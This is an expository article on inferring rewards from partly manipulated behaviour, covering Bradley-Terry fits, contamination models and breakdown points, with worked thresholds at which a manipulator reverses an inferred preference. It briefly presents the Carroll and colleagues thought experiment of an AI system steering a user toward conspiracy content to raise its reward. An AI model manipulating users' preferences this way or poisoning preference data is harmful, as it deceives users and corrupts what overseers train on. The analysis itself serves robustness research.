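# Robust reward inference from contaminated demonstrations and its breakdown point

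## Learning what a person wants when some of their behaviour was manipulated

Reward inference is working out what a person wants from their behaviour or stated preferences. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a tax or price that has no precedent. Computer scientists use it to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down directly, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Both assume that people more often choose what they value more.

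A person's behaviour is weaker evidence of what they want when a drug, pressure from another person or a persuasive computer system has shaped some of it. The record then contains choices the person would not otherwise have made, and these are usually unlabelled. One response is to treat the affected behaviour as outliers and use methods from robust statistics, which designs estimates that can withstand a share of bad data. How well this works depends on how much of the behaviour was manipulated, and how.

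### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and show that econometricians had independently developed much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

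The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states s (the situations a person can be in), actions a, probabilities that describe how each action changes the state, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one stretch of observed behaviour, such as a drive across town, an evening of choices or a batch of comparisons. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

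A perfectly consistent person would always take the action with the highest value. Real people do not, so the learner needs a model that gives every action some probability. The standard one is the softmax choice model:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state. The number σ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the person always picks the best action, and as it grows without limit, they pick at random. Rawat and Rust give the economist's derivation of the formula. At each choice, a separate random shock raises or lowers the value of each action. The person knows the shocks and takes the action with the highest total, while the observer sees only the choice. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with scale σ, the observer's probabilities are exactly those given by the softmax formula.

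Many authors write the same model with an inverse temperature β = 1/σ and read β as a measure of how rational the person is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this form to bring many kinds of evidence under one formula. In their account a demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced, and a comparison is a choice from the two options on display. For two options with rewards r₁ and r₂ the softmax model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

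P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/σ))

Preference learning fits this formula to people's answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. They treated a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards of its steps, and trained a neural network to predict those rewards by maximising the likelihood of the answers. Developers now use the same kind of fit to train the reward models behind chatbots.

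Behaviour does not determine the reward completely. Adding a constant to both r₁ and r₂ does not change the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats only differences of reward as identifiable. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of this difference to the temperature, (r₁ − r₂)/σ, so someone who cares twice as much about the options and is also twice as noisy produces the same choices. The calculations below follow the common convention of fixing σ at 1, which measures rewards in units of the noise.

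### What a manipulated episode is

In a sober episode, the person's choices follow their sober reward, the reward function that describes what they want when nothing is manipulating them. In a manipulated episode, a different reward function replaces it throughout. The shocks in the softmax model are independent for each choice and average out over many choices, whereas a manipulation shifts all the choices in an episode together.

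Parkinson's disease provides a well-documented case. One treatment is dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease*, link these drugs to pathological gambling, impulsive shopping and binge eating. The review *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the rate of pathological gambling at 1.7 to 6.1 per cent among people with Parkinson's disease, against a lifetime rate of roughly 0.9 to 2.5 per cent in the general public. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose usually helps patients who develop the problem. This response is the best reason to attribute the gambling to the drug rather than to a taste the patient already had.

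Persuasive systems are harder to document in this way, and the clearest case is a thought experiment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man called Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. Carroll and colleagues model such cases with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition probabilities cover θ as well as the ordinary state, so the system's actions can change what the person wants.

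In this example, the first exposure lowers Bob's reward by 100 units as judged by his natural standards, and each later exposure raises it by 100 as judged by his influenced standards. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will therefore always influence him if the horizon is longer than two steps.

The notation can represent both of Bob's reward functions, but it doesn't determine which one to prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. Someone therefore has to decide that the natural state is the one that counts. Calling some episodes sober and others contaminated presupposes that decision, which comes before the statistical question of how to recover the sober reward.

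### An evening of reading or gambling

In a small example, a person makes ten choices between reading and gambling each evening. At each choice, they read with probability 0.8 on a sober evening and 0.05 on a manipulated one. Choices within an evening are independent. The learner sees the choices grouped by evening, but not whether an evening was sober or manipulated.

With σ = 1, the Bradley-Terry model converts these probabilities into reward differences. The sober difference between reading and gambling is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The manipulated difference is ln(0.05/0.95) = −ln 19 ≈ −2.944, so the manipulation reverses the preference and makes it stronger.

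Now suppose the learner treats all evenings as equally trustworthy and picks the reward that makes the whole record most likely. This is the pooled fit. Write ε for the contaminated fraction, the share of episodes that were manipulated. Over many evenings the share of choices that go to reading settles at

(1 − ε) × 0.8 + ε × 0.05 = 0.8 − 0.75ε

If one evening in five is manipulated, the share of choices for reading is 0.65 and the fitted difference is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. That is less than half the sober value, and more data will not bring it closer. It also doesn't describe the person in either condition, because it predicts six or seven choices for reading out of ten on a typical evening, while the person averages eight on sober evenings and 0.5 on manipulated ones.

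The result comes from blending the choice probabilities of the two rewards and then taking the logarithm, so it differs from the average of the rewards, which would be 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 2.944 = 0.520. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the general rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as the person's condition on a given evening. They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability with which people prefer an option to the others. With only two options, the one that people chose more often in the pooled record ranks first.

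Borda count is a voting rule, and reward learning can resemble a vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when the people who label the data disagree, Bradley-Terry learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a procedure that merges many people's preferences into one. In the evening example, all the votes come from one person in two conditions, and every manipulated evening counts as a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that voters in such a scheme can gain by misreporting what they want. Similarly, a manipulator who controls enough of the evenings changes the reward that the learner infers.

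A more flexible model of human error does not solve the problem by itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard baseline in which all demonstrators share one reward but each has a different inverse temperature, so some are more careless than others. If each evening had its own inverse temperature instead, the learner could give careless evenings less weight. But carelessness can only move the probability of reading from 0.8 towards 0.5. If the person prefers reading, no positive temperature can produce an evening spent almost entirely on gambling, so the model has to explain the manipulated evenings with a second reward or exclude them.

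### The contamination model and its three versions

Robust statistics sets them aside, and begins with a description of how the bad data got in. If D is the distribution of sober episodes and M is some other distribution, the observed episodes come from

(1 − ε) D + ε M

The theory makes no assumption about M, which could be random noise or the behaviour best suited to misleading the learner. Papers use different letters for the contaminated fraction, but ε always denotes it here.

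In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers uniformly at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. This is the formula above with ε = 0.1 and a coin toss for M. A coin toss weakens a preference but can't reverse it. For example, if a person would choose one option with probability 0.8, mixing in a coin toss keeps that probability above one half at any ε below 1. Manipulation that favours gambling can reverse a preference against it.

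*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines the three versions of the model using an imaginary adversary who contaminates the data. The versions differ in what the adversary knows and may do.

In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, manipulated episodes occur at random. The adversary chooses M, possibly with full knowledge of D and the learner's method, and each episode is then drawn independently from the mixture of D and M. An example is a person who takes a drug on evenings picked by tossing a weighted coin.

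In oblivious contamination, the adversary chooses which episodes to corrupt and what to put there before any sober behaviour has taken place, so its choices cannot depend on that behaviour. The corrupted episodes may depend on one another, which Huber's version does not allow. An example would be an app that schedules a week-long campaign to promote a casino without looking at what its user does in the evenings.

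In strong contamination, an adversary inspects the full set of sober episodes, selects a fraction ε of them and replaces those with arbitrary ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) explains that a strong adversary can remove good points as well as add bad ones, whereas Huber's adversary can only add points. In the evening example, a strong adversary could find the evenings on which the person read most and replace exactly those. A system that watches its user closely and steps in when an evening is turning towards reading would come close to this.

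*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) also classifies adversaries by whether they see the good data and whether they may add points, remove them or both. How much it matters that an adversary sees the data depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues proved that such an adversary forces the learner to collect more data when testing whether a mean is zero, but they report that it does not when estimating a mean, which is closer to reward inference. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that Huber's model is equivalent to a variant whose adversary sees the sample, which supports the view that seeing the data matters less in that model.

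According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), no linear regression method can converge to the true coefficients under Huber or strong contamination while the contaminated fraction stays above some fixed level. A robust method keeps the remaining error small, but more data will not remove it. The paper studies an easier case, in which the corruption affects the measured outcomes independently of the inputs. Estimates can then converge to the truth even when most of the data points are outliers. However, the clean data points in that problem fit the true line exactly, but a person's choices between reading and gambling are noisy. Manipulation concentrated in certain situations would also make the corruption depend on the inputs.

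### What it means to treat manipulation as an outlier

In the literature on inverse reinforcement learning, "robust" often means robust to a wrong model of the environment rather than to contaminated demonstrations. For example, *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) guards against errors in the learner's model of how actions change the state.

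Outlier methods for behaviour assume that most demonstrations are close to optimal for the true reward, while a few may be badly wrong. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, by Zheng, Liu and Ni, shows this assumption most plainly, using the example of taxi driving. Most drivers are experienced and take efficient routes, but a few are new to the job or make detours on purpose to raise the fare. The paper notes that earlier methods treated all the drivers as equally reliable. Applied to manipulation, the assumption becomes that most episodes are unmanipulated and that the manipulated ones look different from them.

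The evening example almost perfectly satisfies the assumption about looks. If the learner sorts evenings by whether the person chose reading at least four times, a sober evening falls below that threshold with probability 0.0009, and a manipulated evening reaches it with probability 0.0010. A single choice would give much less information about which kind of evening it was, so it helps to group choices into episodes.

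Evenings of subtler manipulation are much harder to remove, though each does less damage to the pooled fit than an evening of near-constant gambling. Suppose the manipulation lowered the probability of reading only to 0.6. If the learner counted an evening as sober when the person chose reading at least seven times, 38 per cent of manipulated evenings would pass as sober and 12 per cent of sober evenings would look manipulated. Raising the threshold to eight would reduce the first error to 17 per cent but increase the second to 32 per cent.

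Even if the learner cleanly separates the evenings into one group spent mostly reading and another spent mostly gambling, the choices alone can't show which group reflects what the person wants. The person may be a reader whom something drove to gamble on some evenings, or a gambler whom someone talked into reading on the others, and both explanations fit the choices equally well. The assumption of a sober majority resolves this by treating the larger group as genuine, which is why the usual limit on contamination is one half.

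That majority is not guaranteed when behaviour has been manipulated. It is plausible for taxi drivers, since dishonest ones are presumably few and act separately. But a patient may take a dopamine agonist every day for years, and *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* links the side effects to chronic use of dopaminergic medication. If the learner's record began after the gambling did, it could contain no behaviour unaffected by the drug.

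## The breakdown point and why one half is the usual limit

The limit of one half applies to the breakdown point, a standard measure of robustness defined as the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber popularised a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. In *Breakdown and Groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) asked why the idea had worked so well for some statistical problems and so poorly for others. The *Annals of Statistics* published their paper with several replies, including those by Hampel (2005), Oja (2005), Rousseeuw (2005), Tyler (2005) and He (2005). The debate matters for reward inference because the usual definition assumes an estimate that can grow without bound, and an inferred reward often can't.

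### Three estimators and their breakdown points

Take a sample x of n numbers and an estimator T, a rule that turns the sample into one number. An adversary may replace m of the numbers with any others. The finite-sample breakdown point is

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) × min{ m : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ }

Here the supremum runs over all samples x′ that differ from x in at most m places. The breakdown point is the smallest share of values that the adversary must replace to be able to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Some authors use the largest share that the adversary can replace without being able to do so, which is lower by 1/n. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) uses this second convention, so it gives the mean a breakdown point of 0, where the formula above gives 1/n.

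Suppose a person says on seven evenings how much they would pay for a book, and the answers in pounds are 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13. The mean is 10.43. If manipulation changes the 13 to 1,000, the mean rises to 151.43. A larger false answer would raise it further, without limit, so one bad value in seven is enough to make the mean break down.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest values and averages the rest. With k = 1 the estimate is 10.4, and it stays there when the 13 becomes 1,000, because that value is dropped. If the 12 also becomes 1,000, trimming removes only one of the two false answers, and the estimate rises to 208. The median, the middle value, is 10 and remains 10 with three false answers of 1,000, but becomes 1,000 with four.

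The general formulas are 1/n for the mean, (k + 1)/n for the trimmed mean and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The trimmed-mean formula follows from a theorem in the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003). The j-th smallest value in a sample stays within the range of the original data as long as the adversary replaces no more than the smaller of j − 1 and n − j values. The outermost values that the trimmed mean keeps are the (k + 1)-th from each end, so they stay bounded after k replacements but not after k + 1. Trimming a tenth of a large sample from each end therefore gives a breakdown point of about one tenth. Heavier trimming raises it, and the median is the extreme case.

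### The proof that one half is the most an estimator can reach

For each of the three estimators T, adding t to every value in the sample x raises the estimate by t, so T(x + t) = T(x) + t. Any estimator with this property breaks down by the time half the data are bad, and proving this takes only a clever choice of bad data.

Let the clean sample have an even number of values, n = 2k. The adversary keeps the first k and overwrites the other k with a copy of the first half shifted by t:

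A = (x₁, …, x_k, x₁ + t, …, x_k + t)

Now subtract t from every value in A:

B = (x₁ − t, …, x_k − t, x₁, …, x_k)

B also contains k of the original values, so an adversary could have produced either A or B from the same clean data by corrupting half of it.

Because the estimator shifts with the data, T(A) − T(B) = t. The distance between the two estimates can't exceed the sum of their distances from the clean estimate, which gives

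t ≤ |T(A) − T(x)| + |T(B) − T(x)|

At least one of the two terms on the right is therefore t/2 or more. The adversary can make t arbitrarily large, so at least one of the two corruptions drives the estimate beyond any bound. Oja puts the argument into a single equation by moving half of the clean values instead of copying the other half. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a version that also covers samples of odd size, where the limit is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n. The median reaches this limit.

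The proof relies on the same ambiguity as the case of the reader who sometimes gambles and the gambler who sometimes reads. If someone offers 9, 10, 11, 109, 110 and 111 for the book, they could value it at about 10 but have let a salesman talk them up by 100 on three evenings, or they could value it at about 110 but have been put off by something on the other three.

The adversary in this proof copies the clean data exactly, and Davies and Gather examined how much the result depends on an exact copy. They compared the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ with one that replaces 1.5 + λ with 1.51 + λ. As λ grows, every estimator that shifts with the data must break down at the first sample. The median also breaks down at the second, but other estimators can be designed that do not. Rousseeuw did not consider this a serious weakness, because breakdown is by definition about the worst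 case. Davies and Gather replied in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) with an estimator that searches the data for the pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3. They noted that such a search can succeed as long as the noise doesn't reproduce the pattern.

Bad data can thus outnumber good data without causing breakdown if the bad data are scattered. Tyler pointed out that some estimators with a redescending loss, which gives no weight to very implausible points, do not break down even under 99 per cent contamination of this kind. Manipulated episodes are usually closer to the copied half-sample, because they follow a reward of their own and so form a cluster.

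### The condition behind the limit

The property T(x + t) = T(x) + t is an instance of equivariance, which means that a given transformation of the data changes the estimate in a corresponding way. Nearly every sensible estimate of a typical value has this property, so it is easy to overlook as an assumption. Davies and Gather complained that later authors had treated it as a minor condition and then forgotten it, although the limit of one half depends on it.

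The simplest estimator without equivariance returns the same number whatever the data, so contamination cannot move it and its breakdown point is 1. That estimator has no practical use, but some useful estimators also lack equivariance. If a learner knows in advance that the book is worth between 0 and 50 pounds to anyone, it can confine its estimate to that range, and false answers cannot drive the estimate to infinity. Davies and Gather knew of no one who had shown a limit below 1 on the breakdown point for a reasonable class of estimators without using equivariance.

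Tyler agreed that this undermines the usual informal explanation that nobody can tell good data from bad once more than half are bad. He thought the explanation had a clear meaning only where a suitable family of transformations exists, such as shifts. The proof uses the shift by t to turn one corrupted sample into another and force the two estimates apart.

For a general family of transformations, Davies and Gather proved that the breakdown point of an equivariant estimator is at most

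(1 − Δ)/2

Here Δ is the largest share of the data that a transformation can leave unchanged when repeating it sends the estimate to infinity. A shift of the whole sample moves every value, so Δ = 0 and the limit is one half. In regression, where the learner estimates how much each feature of an option contributes to its rating, Δ can be large. Suppose a person rates 1,000 evenings, only 200 of which involved gambling. Changing the weight on gambling alters the predicted ratings of those 200 evenings and leaves the other 800 unchanged, so Δ is at least 0.8 and the limit is at most 0.1. The adversary needs to corrupt only 100 of the 1,000 ratings, half of those that carry information about gambling.

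The limit of one half does not apply to logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the outcome is the preferred option and the inputs are the differences between the two options' features. The natural transformations of logistic regression include exchanging the two outcomes, which reverses the sign of the weights. A second exchange restores the original weights, so repeated exchanges can't make them grow without bound, and the theorem gives no limit below 1. Davies and Gather describe an equivariant estimator that adds a penalty for extreme predictions to the fitting error. Its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, where k is the number of features, or 0.98 for 1,000 answers about options with 20 features.

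Under the literal definition of breakdown, such an estimator is almost impossible to break. An adversary could write 979 of the 1,000 answers and the fitted weights would still be finite. But those weights would fit the adversary's answers far better than the person's, and a learner that used them could do the opposite of what the person wants.

### What should count as breakdown

Hampel, whose thesis started the subject, did not accept that equivariance was part of the concept. His original definition doesn't mention it, and he explicitly had in mind the example of correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and, in his view, has no equivariance. He wanted the breakdown point to be a flexible tool and wrote that "different needs require different definitions". He kept his own definition asymptotic (about the limit as samples grow) and saw no need for a single general definition for finite samples.

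Davies and Gather disagreed with him about correlation and used a small experiment to show why. They took 20 points whose rank correlation, a measure of how far two quantities rise together, was −0.332. Moving the points one at a time raised the correlation to 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen. Each value described the points reasonably well at that stage, and the correlation never collapsed. They contrasted this with the median of 20 values drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If someone moves the values one by one about 200 units to the right, the median is still about zero after nine moves and jumps to about 100 at the tenth. They thought only the second case should be called breakdown.

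Several of the others broadly agreed with Hampel, who argued for remembering the spirit of the definition rather than its letter. He gave the example of a classification rule, which can reasonably be called broken when it does no better than a random guess. Oja listed four possible definitions. One of them, based on work by Genton and Lucas, counts an estimator as broken once contamination stops it from responding to the clean data. Under that definition the constant estimator is broken from the start, so it no longer gets a perfect score.

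Davies and Gather objected that this version ignores how wrong the answer is. Their example was the life expectancies that German law prescribes for insurance companies. A company that had to assume 75 years for every man would have an estimate that doesn't respond to data, but the company could tolerate that. A prescribed figure of 65 would be ruinous, because it is much further from how long men actually live. Tyler had suggested defining breakdown by a relation between the clean and the contaminated answer, without any special value such as infinity, and Davies and Gather could not rule out that someone would find a reasonable definition of that kind.

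### Breakdown as the reversal of a preference

The breakdown point for rewards needs a definition like the one Tyler suggested. Developers often confine rewards to a fixed range, and their penalties on extreme weights have a similar effect, so an infinite error may be impossible. For a learner choosing between two options, only the order of their rewards matters. Let a and b be two options, with the person's sober reward higher for a. The breakdown point for this pair is the smallest contaminated fraction ε at which some distribution M of manipulated episodes can reverse their order in the inferred reward. A tie counts as the point of reversal because any further shift toward b would put b ahead.

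Directions, such as compass bearings, can't go to infinity either, and statisticians have long called an estimated direction broken when contamination turns it by 180 degrees. Davies and Gather showed in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"* that the limit of one half again applies in this setting. They used a transformation that is undone by applying it a second time, like reversing a direction.

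The same argument works for preferences, with the exchange of two names as the transformation. Call a learner neutral if exchanging the names of a and b throughout the data exchanges their inferred rewards. Let D be the distribution of the sober episodes and D̃ the same distribution with the names exchanged. If the adversary chooses M = D̃ and contaminates half of the episodes, the learner sees

½ D + ½ D̃

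Swapping the names of a and b leaves this mixture unchanged, so the reward difference that a neutral learner infers between them must equal its own negative, which makes it zero. No neutral learner can therefore be sure of the right order once half of the episodes are manipulated. A learner that assumed from the outset that everyone prefers reading to gambling could withstand any amount of contamination, but it would not be neutral, and its answer would not depend on the person's behaviour.

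One half is only an upper limit here, and the breakdown point can be far lower. For directions, it falls towards zero as the clean data become more dispersed, because widely scattered bearings have only a weak overall direction. Similarly, if a person's sober choices favour option a only slightly, a small amount of contamination is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

As a result, a breakdown point for rewards is informative only together with the size of the sober difference, because little is lost if a learner confuses two options that the person values almost equally. Davies and Gather identified this issue in the related problem of finding the direction in which a set of data varies most. When the data vary almost equally in two directions, the slightest change can switch which one varies most, which they refused to call breakdown because the switch hardly matters. A breakdown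 point for rewards also belongs to a particular pair of options, so one method can have many breakdown points for the same person.

### The damage done before breakdown

An estimate can be badly wrong at contamination levels well below its breakdown point. The classical definition of breakdown depends only on whether the error is bounded, not on how large the bound is, and Loh calls it "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. The bound for the median of normally distributed data has a short derivation.

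Let the sober values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the adversary place all the manipulated values far to the right. The median m of the mixture is the point with half of all the data below it. Only sober values lie below it, and they make up a share 1 − ε of the data, so

(1 − ε) Φ(m) = ½

where Φ(m) is the probability that a sober value is below m. Solving for m gives the worst-case bias,

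m = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

The bias is the error that remains however large the sample is. For small ε it is approximately 1.25 ε. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such linear approximations are very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, whose breakdown point is 0.5, a quarter and a half of it are ε = 0.125 and ε = 0.25.

| Contaminated fraction ε | Worst-case bias of the median, in standard deviations | Straight-line approximation |
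|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 0.61 |

The linear approximation is good at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.25 it underestimates the true bias by more than 25%. It is useless near ε = 0.5, because the true bias grows without limit while the approximation keeps the same slope.

More data reduce the median's chance error but not its possible bias from contamination. The chance error is about 1.25/√n standard deviations for n clean values, so with 80 values it is 0.14, the same as the possible bias when one tenth of the data is contaminated. With 10,000 values the chance error falls to 0.0125, but the possible bias is still 0.14. A learner that judged its accuracy by the sample size alone would then be about eleven times too confident. Another estimator would not remove the bias. Huber proved in 1964 that for symmetric, single-peaked distributions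 such as the normal, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that shift with the data.

The table also shows which preferences contamination can reverse. Suppose a person scores each evening by how much more they enjoyed reading than gambling, and the sober scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 standard deviations. If a quarter of the scores come from manipulated evenings, the median can move by 0.43 standard deviations, which is enough to put gambling ahead. This level of contamination is only half the median's classical breakdown point.

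Similarly, he argued that when choosing a method there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, and he recommended balancing it against other measures of quality. Davies and Gather suggested comparing estimators by their bias in problems where no acceptable definition of breakdown exists. This comparison doesn't require the error to become infinite, and it may suit rewards as well as a breakdown point does.

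### Rewards with many weights

Each estimate so far has been a single number, but a reward usually has many weights, one for each feature of the options. The one-half limit is harder to reach when several weights must be estimated together.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps a breakdown point of one half, but the result depends on the choice of coordinates. A learner that records a journey's cost and duration could get a different answer from one that records their sum and difference, even though both records contain the same information. Statisticians therefore often require affine equivariance, which means that the estimate transforms in the same way as the data under any shift or invertible linear change of coordinates.

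This stronger requirement makes a high breakdown point harder to achieve. Hampel recalls that a breakdown point of one half seemed easy to achieve until Maronna showed in 1976 that well-behaved equivariant estimators can't exceed about 1/d in d dimensions. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, studied the natural approach of rejecting apparent outliers and averaging the remaining points. They found that various estimators of this type have breakdown points no higher than 1/(d + 1), which is one half in one dimension, 10 per cent in nine and below 5 per cent in 20. They also proposed a generalised median with a breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1), which can reach one third if the data are symmetric.

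Davies and Gather use an example in two dimensions to show how the value 1/(d + 1) can arise. A third of the data lies at each of the points (0, 1), (0, −1) and (√3, 0), which form an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, every affine equivariant estimate must lie at the centre, (1/√3, 0). Moving the data at (√3, 0) to (η√3, 0) stretches the triangle by a factor η along the first axis, so the estimate must move to (η/√3, 0). As η grows, the estimate goes to infinity, although two thirds of the data never moved. In d dimensions the corresponding shape has d + 1 corners, and corrupting the data at one corner, a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the total, is enough.

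Rousseeuw describes affine equivariant estimators with a breakdown point of ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n, which is 49 per cent for 1,000 observations in 20 dimensions. One of them, the minimum covariance determinant estimator, averages the most compact half of the data. This breakdown point assumes that the data are in general position, meaning that no more than d points lie in any one plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent).

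Records of behaviour often violate this assumption. If 800 of 1,000 evenings involved no gambling, those 800 lie in the plane where the amount of gambling is zero. Rousseeuw's argument extends to such cases, and for estimators that keep their answer away from the edge of the data, the limit becomes ⌊(n − h + 1)/2⌋/n, where h is the number of observations that lie on the same flat edge of the data cloud. With h = 800 the limit is 10 per cent, the same as in the regression example.

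Hampel preferred to give up exact affine equivariance. He regarded the estimators that combine it with a breakdown point of one half as pathological, and he noted that gross errors often affect a single coordinate, which makes it natural to treat the coordinates separately. Davies and Gather accepted that requiring affine equivariance is not always justified, but replied that some outliers look ordinary in every single coordinate and stand out only in combination. Manipulation can produce either kind of error. A drug that raises only the appeal of gambling would affect one weight. A persuasive system that changed how a person trades money against time could leave the amount they spend of each looking ordinary, so that the change would show only in the combination.

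## At what fraction a reward fitted to choices reverses

When there are only two options, the inferred reward comes down to one number, the difference between them, and simple algebra gives the contaminated fraction at which it changes sign. In the evening example, the share of choices that go to reading is 0.8 − 0.75ε, and the pooled fit is the logarithm of the odds of reading:

ln( (0.8 − 0.75ε) / (0.2 + 0.75ε) )

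The estimate falls from the sober value of 1.386 to 0.97 when one evening in ten is manipulated, to 0.62 when two are, and to 0.30 when three are. It reaches zero at four in ten. Beyond that, the learner infers that the person prefers gambling, even though most evenings are still sober.

The fitted reward reverses before half the evenings are manipulated because choices are more one-sided on a manipulated evening than on a sober one. On a sober evening, the person chooses reading eight times and gambling twice on average, so reading leads by six. On a manipulated evening, gambling leads by nine. Six sober evenings put reading ahead by 36 choices, and four manipulated evenings cancel that lead exactly.

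### The worst case for the pooled fit

Let p be the probability that a sober person picks the option they value more, and q the probability that they pick it when manipulated. The observed share is (1 − ε)p + εq. Setting this to one half gives the fraction at which the pooled fit reverses:

ε* = (p − ½) / (p − q)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.05 this is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, as before. If q is one half or more, no contaminated fraction below 1 can reverse the preference. The most damaging manipulation makes the person always pick the other option, so that q = 0 and

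ε* = 1 − 1/(2p)

The fitted reward reverses at a fraction of 0.5 for someone who always picks the better option when sober. This is the maximum, and the fraction is lower for people who choose less consistently. It is 0.375 for p = 0.8 and 0.17 for p = 0.6.

Under the softmax model, p depends on the sober reward difference r, and the threshold becomes (1 − e^(−r))/2, which is about r/2 when r is small. A manipulator who controls 5 per cent of the episodes can therefore reverse any preference weaker than about a tenth of the noise scale.

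A better fitting method can't raise this threshold if the learner sees only a set of separate choices. At ε = 1 − 1/(2p), the set contains equal numbers of choices for the two options, so swapping their names changes nothing and a neutral learner must rate them equally. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*, Müller recommends finding such limits before judging any particular estimator.

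These figures assume Huber contamination, in which manipulated evenings fall at random. A strong adversary can choose which evenings to replace, so it needs fewer. Suppose it replaces all the evenings on which the person read ten times (10.7 per cent of the sober record), then some of those on which they read nine times, and fills every replaced evening with gambling. It reaches a tie after replacing 32 per cent of the evenings, compared with 37.5 per cent when they fall at random.

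How easily a ranking of many options can be reversed also depends on how firm the preferences are. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) studied the consensus ranking, the one that disagrees with people's own rankings on the fewest pairs on average. They measured how far an adversary must shift the distribution of rankings to change the consensus by a given amount. When people were almost indifferent between all the items, a small shift could exactly reverse the consensus. When nearly everyone gave the same ranking, the adversary needed a large shift. In an example with four items, a shift of less than 5 per cent could reverse more than half of the pairs.

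They also tried a case in which nearly all the rankings took one of two forms, which differed only in the order of two neighbouring items. An adversary could easily swap those two, but moving the others was much harder. They address this by allowing ties in the consensus and merging items that are too close to separate reliably. A reward learner could similarly treat small differences as undecided. This would protect it from acting on an easily reversed preference but would not recover the preference.

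A few votes can decide a close contest even without a manipulator. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change this ranking most. Dropping 0.003 per cent of the votes was enough to change the top model. They confirmed each change by refitting without those votes, and found that the sensitivity depended on the gap between the scores. Dropping votes isn't the same as adding false ones, but in both cases a narrow lead takes few votes to overturn. Turning 80 votes against 20 into a tie by deletion requires removing 60 of the 100, whereas 501 against 499 requires removing only two of the 1,000.

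### Random flips do less harm than one-sided manipulation

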